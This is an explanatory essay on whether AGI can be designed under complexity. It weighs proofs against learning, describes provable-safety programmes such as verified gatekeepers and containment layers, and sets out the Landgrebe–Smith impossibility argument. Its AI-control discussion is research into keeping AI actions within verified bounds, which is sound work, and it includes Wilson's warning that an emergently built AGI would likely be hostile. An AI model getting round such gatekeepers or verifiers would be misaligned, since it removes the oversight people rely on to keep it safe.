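When P, Q and R are all the same condition, the rule covers something close to Wilson's case. Suppose three accounts, which can be overdrawn, hold £100 in total, and a program can change them only by moving money from one to another. Each transfer leaves the total at £100, so any number of transfers in any order will too. Now suppose the program runs the R pentomino in the Game of Life and, at each step, uses the number of live cells to set the amount and the two accounts. Nobody knows a formula for the balances after 1,000 steps, and the only way to find them is to run the pattern, but they will certainly add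 up to £100.

So a system can be irreducible in most respects and still have a property with a one-line proof. Wilson expected the kind of AGI he had in mind to be complex in some ways and not in others, and said that plenty of existing technology was like that.

### Where the proof stops

The rule for A and B assumes that nothing else changes the list between them. If a third program is running at the same time and can rename people, the list may be out of order again by the time B reads it. Loosemore was worried about parts that constantly interfere with one another in this way. A designer can forbid the interference, as Wilson proposed, but a proof about sorted lists doesn't show whether a machine can still be intelligent under such restrictions. In the concept-builder story, the restrictions are what prevent the machine from being intelligent.

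The proof also has to cover every part. A single routine that charges a penny for each transfer will change the total, no matter how carefully the others were checked.

Parts that are reliable only most of the time are not enough either. If each of 1,000 steps goes right 99.9 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole sequence goes right only about 37 per cent of the time. Wilson ruled out many popular techniques for this sort of reason, including genetic algorithms and some kinds of neural network, because they don't reliably obey constraints. He admitted that this seemed at first to leave nothing powerful enough to build with. After some research he came to believe that there were good replacements, but he presented this only as his personal opinion.

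The hardest requirement is to state the property. "The total is £100" is easy to state and survives combination, but "rational" is much more difficult. For example, three components might each rank three plans consistently: the first prefers X to Y to Z, the second Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. If they vote, a majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X, so the combined system has circular preferences even though each component is consistent. Wilson could answer that a majority vote is not a rational framework. But then whether the combined system is rational depends almost entirely on the framework, and he wrote that he had no space to say fully what he meant by "rational".

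Wilson also distinguished between whether a machine would keep its goal and which goal it should be given. He supported Yudkowsky's work on the first question but was quite sceptical of his ideas about the second. The distinction matters because a proof that a machine's goals won't change is of little use if those goals were bad to begin with.

### The dispute over guarantees

Loosemore thought the whole search was misguided. He argued that if every working AGI is a complex system, nobody can absolutely guarantee that one will be friendly, though there might be other signs that it will be. Six weeks later he wrote that "proofs are for mathematicians". He compared demanding a proof about an AGI's behaviour to demanding proof that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. Wilson replied that this only meant that verifiable AGIs would look more like software than like organisms.

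As the three accounts show, a system can be complex and still allow some guarantees, so Loosemore's conclusion also requires that the machine's goals be among the things nobody can derive. That could well be true of some designs. If a machine's aims result from millions of competing units, there may be no particular thing in it for a proof to refer to. A designer can provide one by storing the goal in one place and forcing every other part to consult it. Theorems about the limits of proof for arbitrary programs don't settle the matter, because a designer is free to write only programs that come with proofs.

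Loosemore offered stability instead. He wanted an AGI with a motivational system like a human being's, but without the modules for selfishness and aggression. In *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, a message to another mailing list, he considered a cosmic ray striking the part of the machine responsible for its motives. He thought the ray was about as likely to give the machine new, violent motives as a cosmic ray through a person's body was to give them a working third arm. This argument is about accidental damage. It doesn't show that the original motives will be the ones the designer intended, or that they will survive years of learning.

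Loosemore proposed to study that by experiment. He would give small artificial minds different motivational systems and watch how they behaved under threat in simple virtual worlds. Wilson thought this sounded reasonable as research, and close to what Goertzel had in mind, but wildly unsafe as a way to arrive at the motives of a powerful machine. Trial and error there, he wrote, would "probably get everyone killed". When Loosemore said that Wilson's side had only armchair speculation and no workable theory of Friendly AI, Wilson conceded that he had no such theory and wasn't working on one. He expected that Loosemore would call theoretical physics armchair speculation too if its successes were easier to ignore. Theories of Friendly AI take years of preliminary work, he said, and he could see the Singularity Institute making steady progress on it.

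Wilson thought that people could probably also build an AGI by "emergence", given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, and that the result would very likely be hostile to human goals. If clean design were the only way, he wrote, "we'd sleep a lot safer at night". The success of trained networks therefore refutes the parable but not Wilson. However, the companies that make the leading systems of 2026 trained them instead of following his programme, and nobody can point to where in such a network its goals are written down.

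### Provable safety since 2024

More recent proposals often leave the AI as it is and ask for proofs about what it produces. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. A specification might require, for example, that

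Pr(harm | the AI's plan) ≤ Pr(harm | doing nothing) + ε

where the model supplies both probabilities and ε is a small extra risk that people have agreed to accept.

Such a guarantee can fail if the model is wrong. Suppose a verifier proves that a controller will never let a reservoir overflow, using a model in which at most 500 cubic metres of water flow in per second. The proof doesn't cover a storm that brings 800. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes this objection in general form and adds that checking a fixed plan doesn't guarantee that an AI will stay safe as it keeps learning. Verification also has a logical limit. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed formal verifier can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours are complex enough. However, an AI can still restrict itself to actions that come with their own proofs.

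Wilson's idea of building from sound components reappears in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists work on building systems from smaller verified parts, from the hardware upward. It also lists attempts to turn some of what a network has learned into verified code. It illustrates the limit of this approach with a physicist who can program a rocket's steering but not how they recognise their own mother. Much of intelligence may be just as hard to program as that recognition.

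The British research agency ARIA has funded this approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said it had dropped plans to fund specialised AI systems because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. By May 2026, Ammann judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. By then the programme had moved £18 million towards tools for writing and checking proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application.

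Security is a sensible place to start, because the properties are easier to state and the method has worked there. HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, used verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system. These components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. However, the labour required grew steeply with the size of the system.

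AI is now reducing that labour. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that success rates for automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. When models had to write the code and prove it correct, they succeeded 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27 per cent in Lean, a more general proof language. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a program as short as 300 lines of Python can check it. Researchers have also begun to verify the software around AI agents. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proved that one such layer enforces its rules whatever action the AI chooses, although the proof does not cover truthfulness or hardware faults.

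Proofs about networks themselves are harder, and Ammann accepts that directly proving that a neural controller keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. One alternative is to find a certificate, such as a quantity that falls at every step until the system reaches a safe resting state, as a ball in a bowl loses energy until it settles at the bottom. An AI can do the difficult search for such a quantity, and a simple program can check it. People still have to decide which states count as safe, and the programme is funding research on how those affected should make that choice.

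## The reply from learning: hierarchies built from experience

Unlike Wilson, Porter and Goertzel did not want to limit a designer to parts with provable effects. They expected a general intelligence to have many adaptive, interacting parts, and they relied on learning to keep them organized. The system would pick out simple patterns in its experience, build larger patterns from those, and keep the ones that helped it predict events or reach its goals. Each layer would be built from patterns that had already proved useful, and a bad pattern would lose support before much else depended on it. If this is right, nobody has to derive a mind from its local rules, because experience corrects the mind's structure as it grows.

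### Porter's hierarchies and guiding hands

In July 2008, Porter told another member of the AGI list that he wanted a machine's knowledge to form two kinds of hierarchy. Hierarchies of composition build wholes from parts, and hierarchies of generalisation group particular things under broader kinds.

Porter's example of composition was speech recognition. The lowest layer describes the sound in slices of about 10 milliseconds, using 16 to 64 numbers for each slice. The next layer recognises phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, as sequences of three such patterns, with different versions depending on the phonemes before and after. Above that are words, and then pairs and triples of words that tend to occur together. At 32 numbers a slice, one second of speech takes 3,200 numbers at the bottom and perhaps three words at the top. Porter also wanted inference to run downwards. If the sound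 could be either "bath" or "path", the preceding word "garden" makes "path" much more likely.

The two hierarchies are closely related. *Do the inference rules of categorical logic make sense?*, another message to the list, observes that a step down in composition can also be a step up in generalisation. "Red, round and edible" describes cherries and some apples. Removing "edible" leaves a description of a broader class, which includes red snooker balls.

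Porter thought the machine would have to learn most of this, because a human-level AGI needs far too much knowledge for people to program, and "we don't even begin to understand all the types of things" it has to know. But he saw no reason to exclude hand-written symbols, and expected to combine them with learned structure.

Porter had explained in December 2007 why he thought such a system would behave sensibly. In his design, most new thoughts come from recalling similar situations, generalising from them, adapting the result to the present case and combining pieces, with some randomness. The "guiding hands" are memories of what worked and what failed in similar circumstances. He also wanted nearly the same architecture throughout the machine, which would leave fewer settings for a designer to get wrong.

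His model for this was Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that solves letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?" Many small routines compete to propose ways of grouping and matching the letters, and chance helps decide which routines run. As the proposals begin to fit together, the program relies less on chance, and it usually arrives at ijl. Porter took Loosemore to agree that Copycat controls complexity fairly well. He guessed that the same kind of guidance would work on a far larger scale, and agreed that people should test it on bigger and bigger projects.

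Porter gave no calculation, but a simple one shows why millions of hands might help. Suppose 1,001 memories each favour the right action with probability 0.55, independently of one another. A majority of them will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. Errors accumulate over a chain of steps, but they mostly cancel in a majority vote among many independent memories. But if the memories all come from the same unrepresentative experience, they aren't independent, so they can all be wrong together and adding more doesn't help.

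Porter was also less confident about learning in general than his slogan suggests, and wrote that he wasn't sure everything learned is safer than what people design. Goertzel's Novamente included MOSES, a learning tool based on genetic algorithms. Porter expected many such tools interacting to be harder to control than his own more direct use of recorded experience, though he admitted he didn't know. His defence therefore applies better to his own design than to Goertzel's.

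### Goertzel's equation

Goertzel had been working on a similar idea for longer. In *From Complexity to Creativity* he asked whether complexity science was ready to model the mind, and answered "a guarded yes". In his theory, simple structures combine into larger ones until they form a hierarchy that tends to maintain itself.

Goertzel (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Analysis of Focused Cognition*, came close to Loosemore's position. He wrote that it is very difficult to construct low-level mechanisms that produce the desired high-level behaviour. He attributed this to limited computing power rather than the messiness of evolution, suggesting that any system that has to think well under that limit will need many mechanisms with overlapping purposes.

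Goertzel thought the parts had to be designed and tuned to work together, with the desired emergent behaviour in mind. He did not think one could put reasonable algorithms into the boxes of a general plan and wait for intelligence to emerge. *Complexity and incremental AGI design* (2007), a blog post from the same period, argues instead that low-level design is not critical, and that a builder can put the brain's high-level patterns on top of any base that is easier to understand. If Goertzel is right, that is unlikely to work. But his own approach is laborious, as he acknowledged, because work on each component has to take account of all the others. Ten parts that all affect one another form 45 pairs to consider, in addition to any larger groups.

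To describe what all these mechanisms do together, he proposed the equation

S(t + 1) = B(F(S(t) + I(t)))

with these symbols:

- t counts the rounds of the process.
- S(t) is a set of items that makes up part of the system's knowledge at round t.
- I(t) is the set of items that arrive from the outside world in that round, and the plus sign puts the two sets together.
- F is forward synthesis. It combines items into new ones, simplifies the results and keeps those that look most promising for the current goal.
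- B is backward synthesis. It searches for items that would produce the present ones if combined, and prefers simple answers.

The system alternates between combining ideas and explaining the result, and each round starts where the last one ended. For example, it may believe that the dog barks at strangers and then hear the dog barking. Forward synthesis combines these into the idea that a stranger is at the door. Backward synthesis then looks for something that would explain a stranger, and finds a memory that a parcel is due today.

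Goertzel was interested in what survives many rounds of this. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a process tends towards from many starting points. For example, entering any number into a calculator set to radians and repeatedly pressing the cosine key brings the display to about 0.739. In a strange attractor, the process stays within a limited region but never settles on one value or a repeating cycle.

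He suggested that the self is an attractor of his equation. The system observes its own behaviour and infers what kind of system would act that way. It uses the resulting model of itself to choose its next actions, which give it more behaviour to explain. After enough rounds in early childhood, he thought, the model changes very little. Attention works similarly, with a few ideas repeatedly bringing one another back into focus while related ideas come and go. He added that the self is not strictly an attractor in the mathematical sense, since it shifts over the years, and that an AI able to rewrite itself might never have a stable self.

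Anyone can check the claim about the cosine because the function is fully specified. F and B are only outlines until someone decides how items combine, what counts as simpler and how to score a promising result. Most kinds of thinking would fit the outline, so the equation alone can't be used to predict whether a self will appear. Goertzel described the emergence of self and attention in Novamente as "hypothesized, not yet observed in experiments", and the paper reports no experiment. He also thought that proving his broader hypothesis about human-level minds would need mathematics far beyond what exists.

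Even if Goertzel was right, someone would have to run the system to find out, which is what Bedau means by weak emergence. Goertzel's view was therefore compatible with the disconnect, which he hoped to understand well enough to encourage the right outcome. In an interview, Goertzel (2007) said he had spent a lot of time working out in theory how such structures could emerge from Novamente's lower-level learning, and that he thought most others in the field had not tried.

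The project's successor in 2026 is Hyperon. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes software agents called OmegaClaw that combine parts of Hyperon with a large language model. The language model handles the conversation, another layer of software lets the agent use a computer and the internet, and Hyperon adds symbolic memory and reasoning. He writes that the result has "a distinct cognitive feel" but is not yet human-level AGI. The impression of one of its builders is weak evidence for an emergent self. It is also hard to tell how much of the effect comes from Hyperon, since the agent's fluent conversation comes from the language model, which was trained by other methods.

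### Simon's watchmakers

The classic argument for building in layers is much older than this debate. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and then joins ten larger units into a watch. When she is interrupted, she loses only the unit she is working on.

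Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either of them adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch without interruption with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Hora finishes a unit with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Simon compared them by multiplying three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 units for each watch, where Tempus completes one, which puts her at a disadvantage of 111.
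- Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption and Hora about 5, which gives her an advantage of 20.
- For each success, Tempus needs 0.99¹⁰ ÷ 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as many attempts.

So Hora's advantage is about 21,000 × 20 ÷ 111, which is nearly 4,000.

This estimate slightly favors Hora, because most of her attempts succeed and take ten parts' worth of work, not five. More exactly, the average number of parts someone must add to complete a unit of n parts is (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01. This is about 2.3 million for Tempus and 10.6 for each of Hora's units, or 1,174 for her whole watch. Tempus still does about 2,000 times as much work as Hora.

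Simon's other idea was near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly inside a module and only weakly between modules. Heat in a building is an example. Divide each of two rooms into halves, let the halves of a room exchange heat at a fast rate k, and let each half exchange heat with its counterpart in the other room at a slow rate ε. If A and B are the average temperatures of the rooms, the fast exchange cancels out and leaves

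dA/dt = ε(B − A) and dB/dt = ε(A − B).

With k at 10 per hour and ε at 0.1, differences inside a room halve about every two minutes and differences between rooms about every three and a half hours. After a quarter of an hour, one number per room is enough to predict the rest of the day. Coarse-graining means replacing the details with a simpler, larger-scale description whose future values can be predicted from its present ones. Where this works, there is no global-local disconnect for the behaviour being described.

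This supports Porter and Goertzel only if minds are built that way. The AI researcher Thórisson holds that the human mind is a large system of many different, densely coupled parts, and that such systems are notoriously hard to understand and model. Goertzel himself insists that every component needs tuning to all the others, which also suggests dense coupling. Simon suggested that people may notice mainly hierarchical systems because those are the ones they can understand.

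The watchmakers also know what a watch is. Hora's method keeps good units intact once she has made them, but she can't use it to work out which ten parts belong together. A learning system has to learn this from its mistakes.

### How one error reaches every weight

A neural network's mistake appears at the output, but the weights responsible may be many layers below. Researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem. The usual solution is backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986.

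The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit. The input is x = 2. The hidden unit multiplies it by a weight w₁ = 0.5, so its signal is h = 1. The output unit multiplies that by w₂ = 3, so the output is y = 3. The right answer is 1, so the loss is L = ½(y − 1)² = 2.

The method starts at the output and works back:

- If y rises slightly, L rises at a rate of y − 1 = 2.
- If w₂ rises slightly, y rises at a rate of h = 1, so L rises at a rate of 2 × 1 = 2.
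- If h rises slightly, y rises at a rate of w₂ = 3, so L rises at a rate of 2 × 3 = 6.
- If w₁ rises slightly, h rises at a rate of x = 2, so L rises at a rate of 6 × 2 = 12.

With a step size of 0.01, w₂ falls to 2.98 and w₁ to 0.38. The output is now about 2.26, and the loss has fallen from 2 to about 0.80.

A large network works the same way. Let zⱼ be the total input to unit j, f the function it applies to that total, and δⱼ the rate at which the loss changes with zⱼ. Then

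δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ

where the sum runs over the units k that receive j's signal, and wₖⱼ is the weight on the connection from j to k. The gradient for a weight is δⱼ times the signal arriving through it. One pass forward and one pass back give the gradients for every weight in the network. The obvious alternative, to nudge each weight separately and see what happens, would take a billion extra forward passes for a network with a billion weights.

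Backpropagation changes each weight by a local rule, using only the signal that reaches the weight from below and the error that reaches it from above. But that error carries information about the performance of the whole network. In the Game of Life, no cell gets any signal about whether a glider is holding together, and changing one entry in the rule can destroy the glider. A tiny change to one weight usually changes a network's output only slightly, so a small improvement can usually be detected. Backpropagation therefore supplies a hint about how to change every weight at every step, which the engineer in the concept-builder story lacks.

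This differs from Hora's work in one respect. Hora finishes a unit and leaves it alone, but gradient descent normally changes all the layers at once, so the higher layers have to keep adjusting as the lower ones shift.

### How much data a hierarchy needs

Hints are useful only if a system can pick them out from a reasonable number of examples. Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues studied this in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2024), using an artificial task they called the random hierarchy model.

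The task is to name the class that a string of symbols belongs to. To make a string, the researchers start with one of n classes. A fixed table lists m different groups of s symbols that can stand for that class, and they pick one at random. They replace each of those symbols in the same way, using a second table, and so on for L levels. The tables are random, except that no group stands for two different classes or symbols. The finished string has sᴸ symbols, and the network receives only the string and its class.

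Different groups that stand for the same symbol are synonyms, and the network has to discover them. It can do so because synonyms go with the same classes equally often. With few examples, chance hides this. Each additional level mixes in another random choice and weakens the link between a group at the bottom and the class at the top by a factor of about √m. Noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so each level multiplies the data needed by m. The researchers' formula for the number of examples a deep network needs is therefore

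P* ≈ n·mᴸ

Once the network treats the lowest synonyms as the same, the remaining problem has one level fewer, and the network already has enough data to solve it. In the experiments, deep networks began to ignore swaps between synonyms and to classify new strings correctly at about this number of examples.

For n = 8, m = 4 and s = 2, the formula gives these figures:

| Levels | Symbols in a string | Examples needed, roughly | Possible strings |
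|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 512 | 131,072 |
| 4 | 16 | 2,048 | 8.6 billion |
| 5 | 32 | 8,192 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |

Doubling the length of the string quadruples the data needed, while the number of possible strings grows exponentially. Networks with a single hidden layer, by contrast, needed a number of examples that grew exponentially with the length of the string. This result comes closest to proving Porter's intuition about layers, and it derives a fact about the whole network from the structure of the data.

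It also depends on the lower layers being informative on their own. Suppose instead that each string has 64 random bits, and its class depends on whether an unknown set of 32 of those bits contains an odd number of ones. A network can compute this in layers too, by combining bits in pairs, then fours, then eights. But even 31 of the 32 bits together give no information about the class, so finding part of the answer does not improve the network's predictions, and gradient descent has practically nothing to follow. Someone who knows the form of the answer can find the 32 positions from about 70 examples by solving simultaneous equations. In this case Yudkowsky's demand for insight is right, and Loosemore's engineer would get no hints from partial progress.

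Most of what people want machines to learn is evidently not like that, or today's networks would not work. Later research has moved towards more realistic cases. In 2025 Alessandro Favero, Wyart and colleagues studied diffusion models, networks that learn to generate data by removing noise from it. When trained on little data, these produced strings that were coherent only over short stretches, and with more data the coherent stretches grew longer. That year the same group also compared convolutional networks with transformers, the type behind today's language models, on next-symbol prediction. Convolutional networks process neighbouring symbols first and apply the same weights everywhere. They improved faster with data because this built-in structure matched the way the strings had been made.

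In 2026, Cagnetta, Wyart and two colleagues applied the reasoning to ordinary text. If the correlation between words n places apart falls as n^(−β), then noise of about P^(−1/2) in a training text of P words hides the weaker correlations, and a model can use only about P^(1/(2β)) words of context. If the remaining uncertainty about the next word also approaches its minimum as n^(−γ) when the context grows to n words, the model's avoidable error should fall as P^(−γ/(2β)). The researchers measured β and γ in two collections of text, and the formula matched the improvement of small language models that they trained from scratch. The formula predicts a model's average error but not which abilities it will have.

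### What learning leaves to the designer

Loosemore had replied to Porter that one must distinguish the mechanisms a system learns from those people design. A system that builds some of its own mechanisms leaves its designers fewer things to specify. But they still have to choose the mechanisms that do the building, and test what behaviour each choice produces.

His example of an early choice that might rule out full intelligence fits Novamente. A designer might decide at the start to store every fact with two numbers, one for how true it is and one for how reliable that estimate is. Nobody knows whether this will still work when the system is large and the facts are complicated. Comparing convolutional networks with transformers shows that such choices matter, even if neither of those was fatal.

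So learning removes much less of the disconnect than it may seem to. Each step of gradient descent has a proper derivation, because for a small change Δᵢ in each weight wᵢ,

change in L ≈ Σᵢ Δᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ

This connects the local changes with the global loss, but it holds only near the present weights, so the machine has to recalculate all the gradients after each step. After a million steps the network may translate Welsh, but nobody has derived that skill from the update rule. Loosemore wrote in 2005 that designers could not be sure what they would get until they had built a complete version that "grows up whilst interacting with a real environment". That is still broadly true of trained networks, although the environment is usually a body of text and a set of exercises.

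The reply from learning does refute the last step of Loosemore's argument, that a designer who cannot derive the local rules can only guess at them. Gradient descent finds good weights without anyone deriving them and without blind search. It requires a loss that measures partial success, a task whose parts give some clue to the whole, and a design in which small changes have small effects. People still find suitable designs largely by trial and error, which is fairly close to the programme of experiments he recommended.

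### When the surroundings change

Learning corrects only errors that have occurred. A hierarchy can therefore be stable and accurate on familiar data but fail on unfamiliar data, with no sign of the problem during training.

A network with two weights is enough to show this. The real cue, a, is either +1 or −1, and the right answer always equals a. A second cue, b, is irrelevant, but in the training data it always equals 2a. The output is w₁a + w₂b. Starting from zero, gradient descent increases w₂ twice as fast as w₁, because b is twice as large. It stops at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, where the output is 0.2a + 0.8a = a and the loss is zero. If the network is then used where b equals −2a, the output becomes 0.2a − 0.8a = −0.6a, which always has the wrong sign. More training on the original data would not correct this, because the network makes no errors on that data.

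John Zech and colleagues found something like this in 2018 with networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, a network trained at two American hospitals ranked the pair correctly about 93 per cent of the time on new images from those hospitals, but about 82 per cent of the time on images from a third. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the two training hospitals, so an image's source was a useful clue to the diagnosis that had nothing to do with the lungs. Today's models learn from much more varied data, which makes such coincidences rarer, but no dataset can cover every situation.

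Loosemore predicted a slightly different failure. He expected a system to gradually stop working as it grew, whereas the two-weight network still runs normally but gives wrong answers. He did, however, predict that trouble would appear in unfamiliar, open surroundings.

Porter might reply that his machine would go on learning. That helps, but if the two-weight network now trains only on the new cases, it loses almost everything it learned from the old ones. Its weights move to w₁ = 0.52 and w₂ = −0.24, which give the right answer on the new cases, but its output on the old cases drops to 0.04a. If it trains on old and new cases together, only one pair of weights fits both, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and the network relies on the real cue alone. A machine that keeps a record of its experience, as Porter wanted, can do this by going back over old cases while it learns from new ones, but only after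 it has encountered the new cases and got them wrong.

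## The stronger claim that machine intelligence is impossible

Porter wanted a machine that would keep learning as its surroundings changed. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that no machine could do this well enough to be generally intelligent. They reason that people, conversations and markets keep changing in ways no mathematical model can follow, and that a computer can only run mathematical models. They conclude that every way of designing AI will fail to produce general intelligence, whereas Loosemore expected this of one way.

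### The argument in premises

They set out the argument in the book's foreword. Slightly shortened, it goes:

1. An AGI would have to be at least roughly as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nerves, as far as they produce thought) in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts it.
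4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "impossible" mainly to mean that mathematics rules out machine intelligence, whatever the technology. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and say that overcoming the obstacle would take discoveries greater than the invention of calculus. They extend the conclusion to much simpler minds, denying in their book that engineers will ever match the intelligence of a crow and, in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), that they will match even that of an insect.

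Loosemore thought AGI was possible, and his programme of experiments doesn't require premise 3, because the experimenter learns what a design does by watching it. In 2021, Landgrebe and Smith argued that if a device made by trial and error works, someone has or could build a mathematical model of it, accurate almost to the limits of measurement. A neural network is an algorithm, so in their view it already meets this condition. But their argument helps Loosemore, because if every success by trial and error can be modelled, the lack of a model beforehand is no reason to expect trial and error to fail.

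The two sides also mean different things by "complex system". Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in equations and rules. They count every computer program as a logic system, however complicated, so the Game of Life, Loosemore's favourite example of complexity, isn't complex by their definition. Loosemore's disconnect can arise inside a computer, whereas Landgrebe and Smith describe a gap between computers and the living world.

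### Adequate models, phase spaces and ergodicity

The philosopher Jonathan Simon collects the book's definitions in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024). A model is synoptic if one can use it to engineer a system or a component, or to emulate its behaviour. It is adequate if it meets certain requirements, either because it is almost exact or because its errors don't matter for the purpose. For example, a forecast that is usually right about tomorrow's rain is adequate for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not for choosing a wedding date next June.

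The book lists seven features of complex systems, including chaos, an external energy supply and dependence on context. The argument against machine learning relies mainly on two others.

One is a changing phase space. A system's phase space has one dimension for each variable that describes its state. A swinging pendulum needs two variables, its angle and its speed. For twenty children in a playground, a modeller might start with eighty, two for each child's position and two for its velocity. If the children then start a game of tag, it matters who is "it", and none of the eighty variables records that. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a model defined over one set of variables becomes invalid when the system acquires new ones, and that living systems acquire new ones all the time.

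Text partly avoids this problem, because a fixed set of symbols can represent something new. The letters of the alphabet can spell a word that no one has coined yet. Similarly, a language model with a fixed list of word fragments can take in a description of a game that children have just invented, though it may still respond foolishly.

The other feature is non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. In symbols, if X(t) is the quantity of interest at time t and E[X] is its average over all cases,

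(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with £1, and each round a fair coin toss multiplies the money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, and reaches about £131 after 100 rounds. But a typical player has as many bad rounds as good ones, so their money is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds and falls to about half a penny after 100. Only about 14 per cent of players end up ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

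The authors connect this with machine learning. Training reduces a network's average error on past examples, and the usual guarantees apply only if future cases come from the same distribution. If the world is non-ergodic, they say, future cases will come from a different distribution, so a low training error doesn't guarantee a low error on them. They hold that this is always true of human intelligence and its surroundings.

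But non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process unpredictable. A few lines of arithmetic describe the gamble. In an even simpler case, half the coins in a bag have two heads and half have two tails, and someone draws one coin and tosses it forever. Over the whole bag, half of all tosses are heads, but any particular coin gives only heads or only tails, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet after a single toss, anyone can predict all the rest. The authors acknowledge that their gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which lack its regularity. Their argument then depends on that lack of regularity, and they would have to show that human affairs are too irregular for a machine to learn from.

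A system can also work without a guarantee that it will. The networks that read chest X-rays did worse at an unfamiliar hospital, but still much better than guessing.

### Intelligence without a copy of the brain

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher also at Buffalo, rejects premise 2. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) he describes AI as an attempt to find out how much of cognition a computer can perform. Reproducing the brain might be one way to do that, but it isn't the goal. Human abilities vary widely, and a machine would only have to fall within that range. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

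Rapaport also distinguishes two claims in premise 4. The first is that nobody now knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and the second is that no such method can exist. The book's conclusion needs the second, but he thinks its evidence supports only the first. Turing showed that a program that solved the halting problem would lead to a contradiction, so no such program can exist. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. They survey existing methods, find them all inadequate, and add that physicists as great as Feynman and Heisenberg thought the necessary advance impossible. But a survey can miss things. The book lists three types of logic a computer can handle, and Rapaport names three more, including relevance logic, which researchers at his and Smith's own university had used in AI for some forty years.

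Landgrebe and Smith replied to Rapaport that they had never asked for a perfect emulation. They argued that people cannot model such systems at any level of exactness, and don't even understand how a foraging parrot copes with a new situation. Their first point is fair, since their definition of "adequate" does not require perfection. But if adequacy depends on the requirements, and the requirement is to cope about as well as people do, a machine that did so would refute premise 4. Nobody can rule out such a machine just by listing features of the brain.

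They sometimes ask for more than people can manage. They say self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Rapaport answers that human drivers have never offered that, and that we should compare the number of serious accidents instead. *Your Book Review* (2023), published anonymously on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that the book's argument is really about safety. People often build things they don't understand, so complexity may not stop them from building an AI, but it could prevent them from ever guaranteeing that it is safe. Complexity doesn't rule out every kind of guarantee, however. The three bank accounts in Wilson's case always held £100 in total, although nobody could predict the individual balances.

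### Predicting one hurricane and making another

Simon accepts for the sake of argument that nobody can adequately model a fully complex system, and argues that AGI would still not be ruled out. Forecasters can't say days ahead which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, nobody may ever build a model that makes all the same choices as a particular person, but an AGI only has to be another system with human-level intelligence.

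The chaotic rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) shows the difference between predicting a particular process and producing another like it. If a copy starts with an error of one part in a billion, the error roughly doubles at each step, so after about 30 steps the copy is useless for predicting the original. Yet in the long run both will almost certainly spend a third of their steps below 0.25 and half of them above 0.5, so the copy is still a perfectly good example of the same kind of process.

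This process is ergodic, and Landgrebe and Smith would say that a brain isn't. Rapaport thinks simulated cognition would be real cognition, just as a simulated calculation gives a real answer, although a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet. These arguments show that being unable to predict one system with human-level intelligence does not rule out building a second. Simon admits they don't show that anyone can build it.

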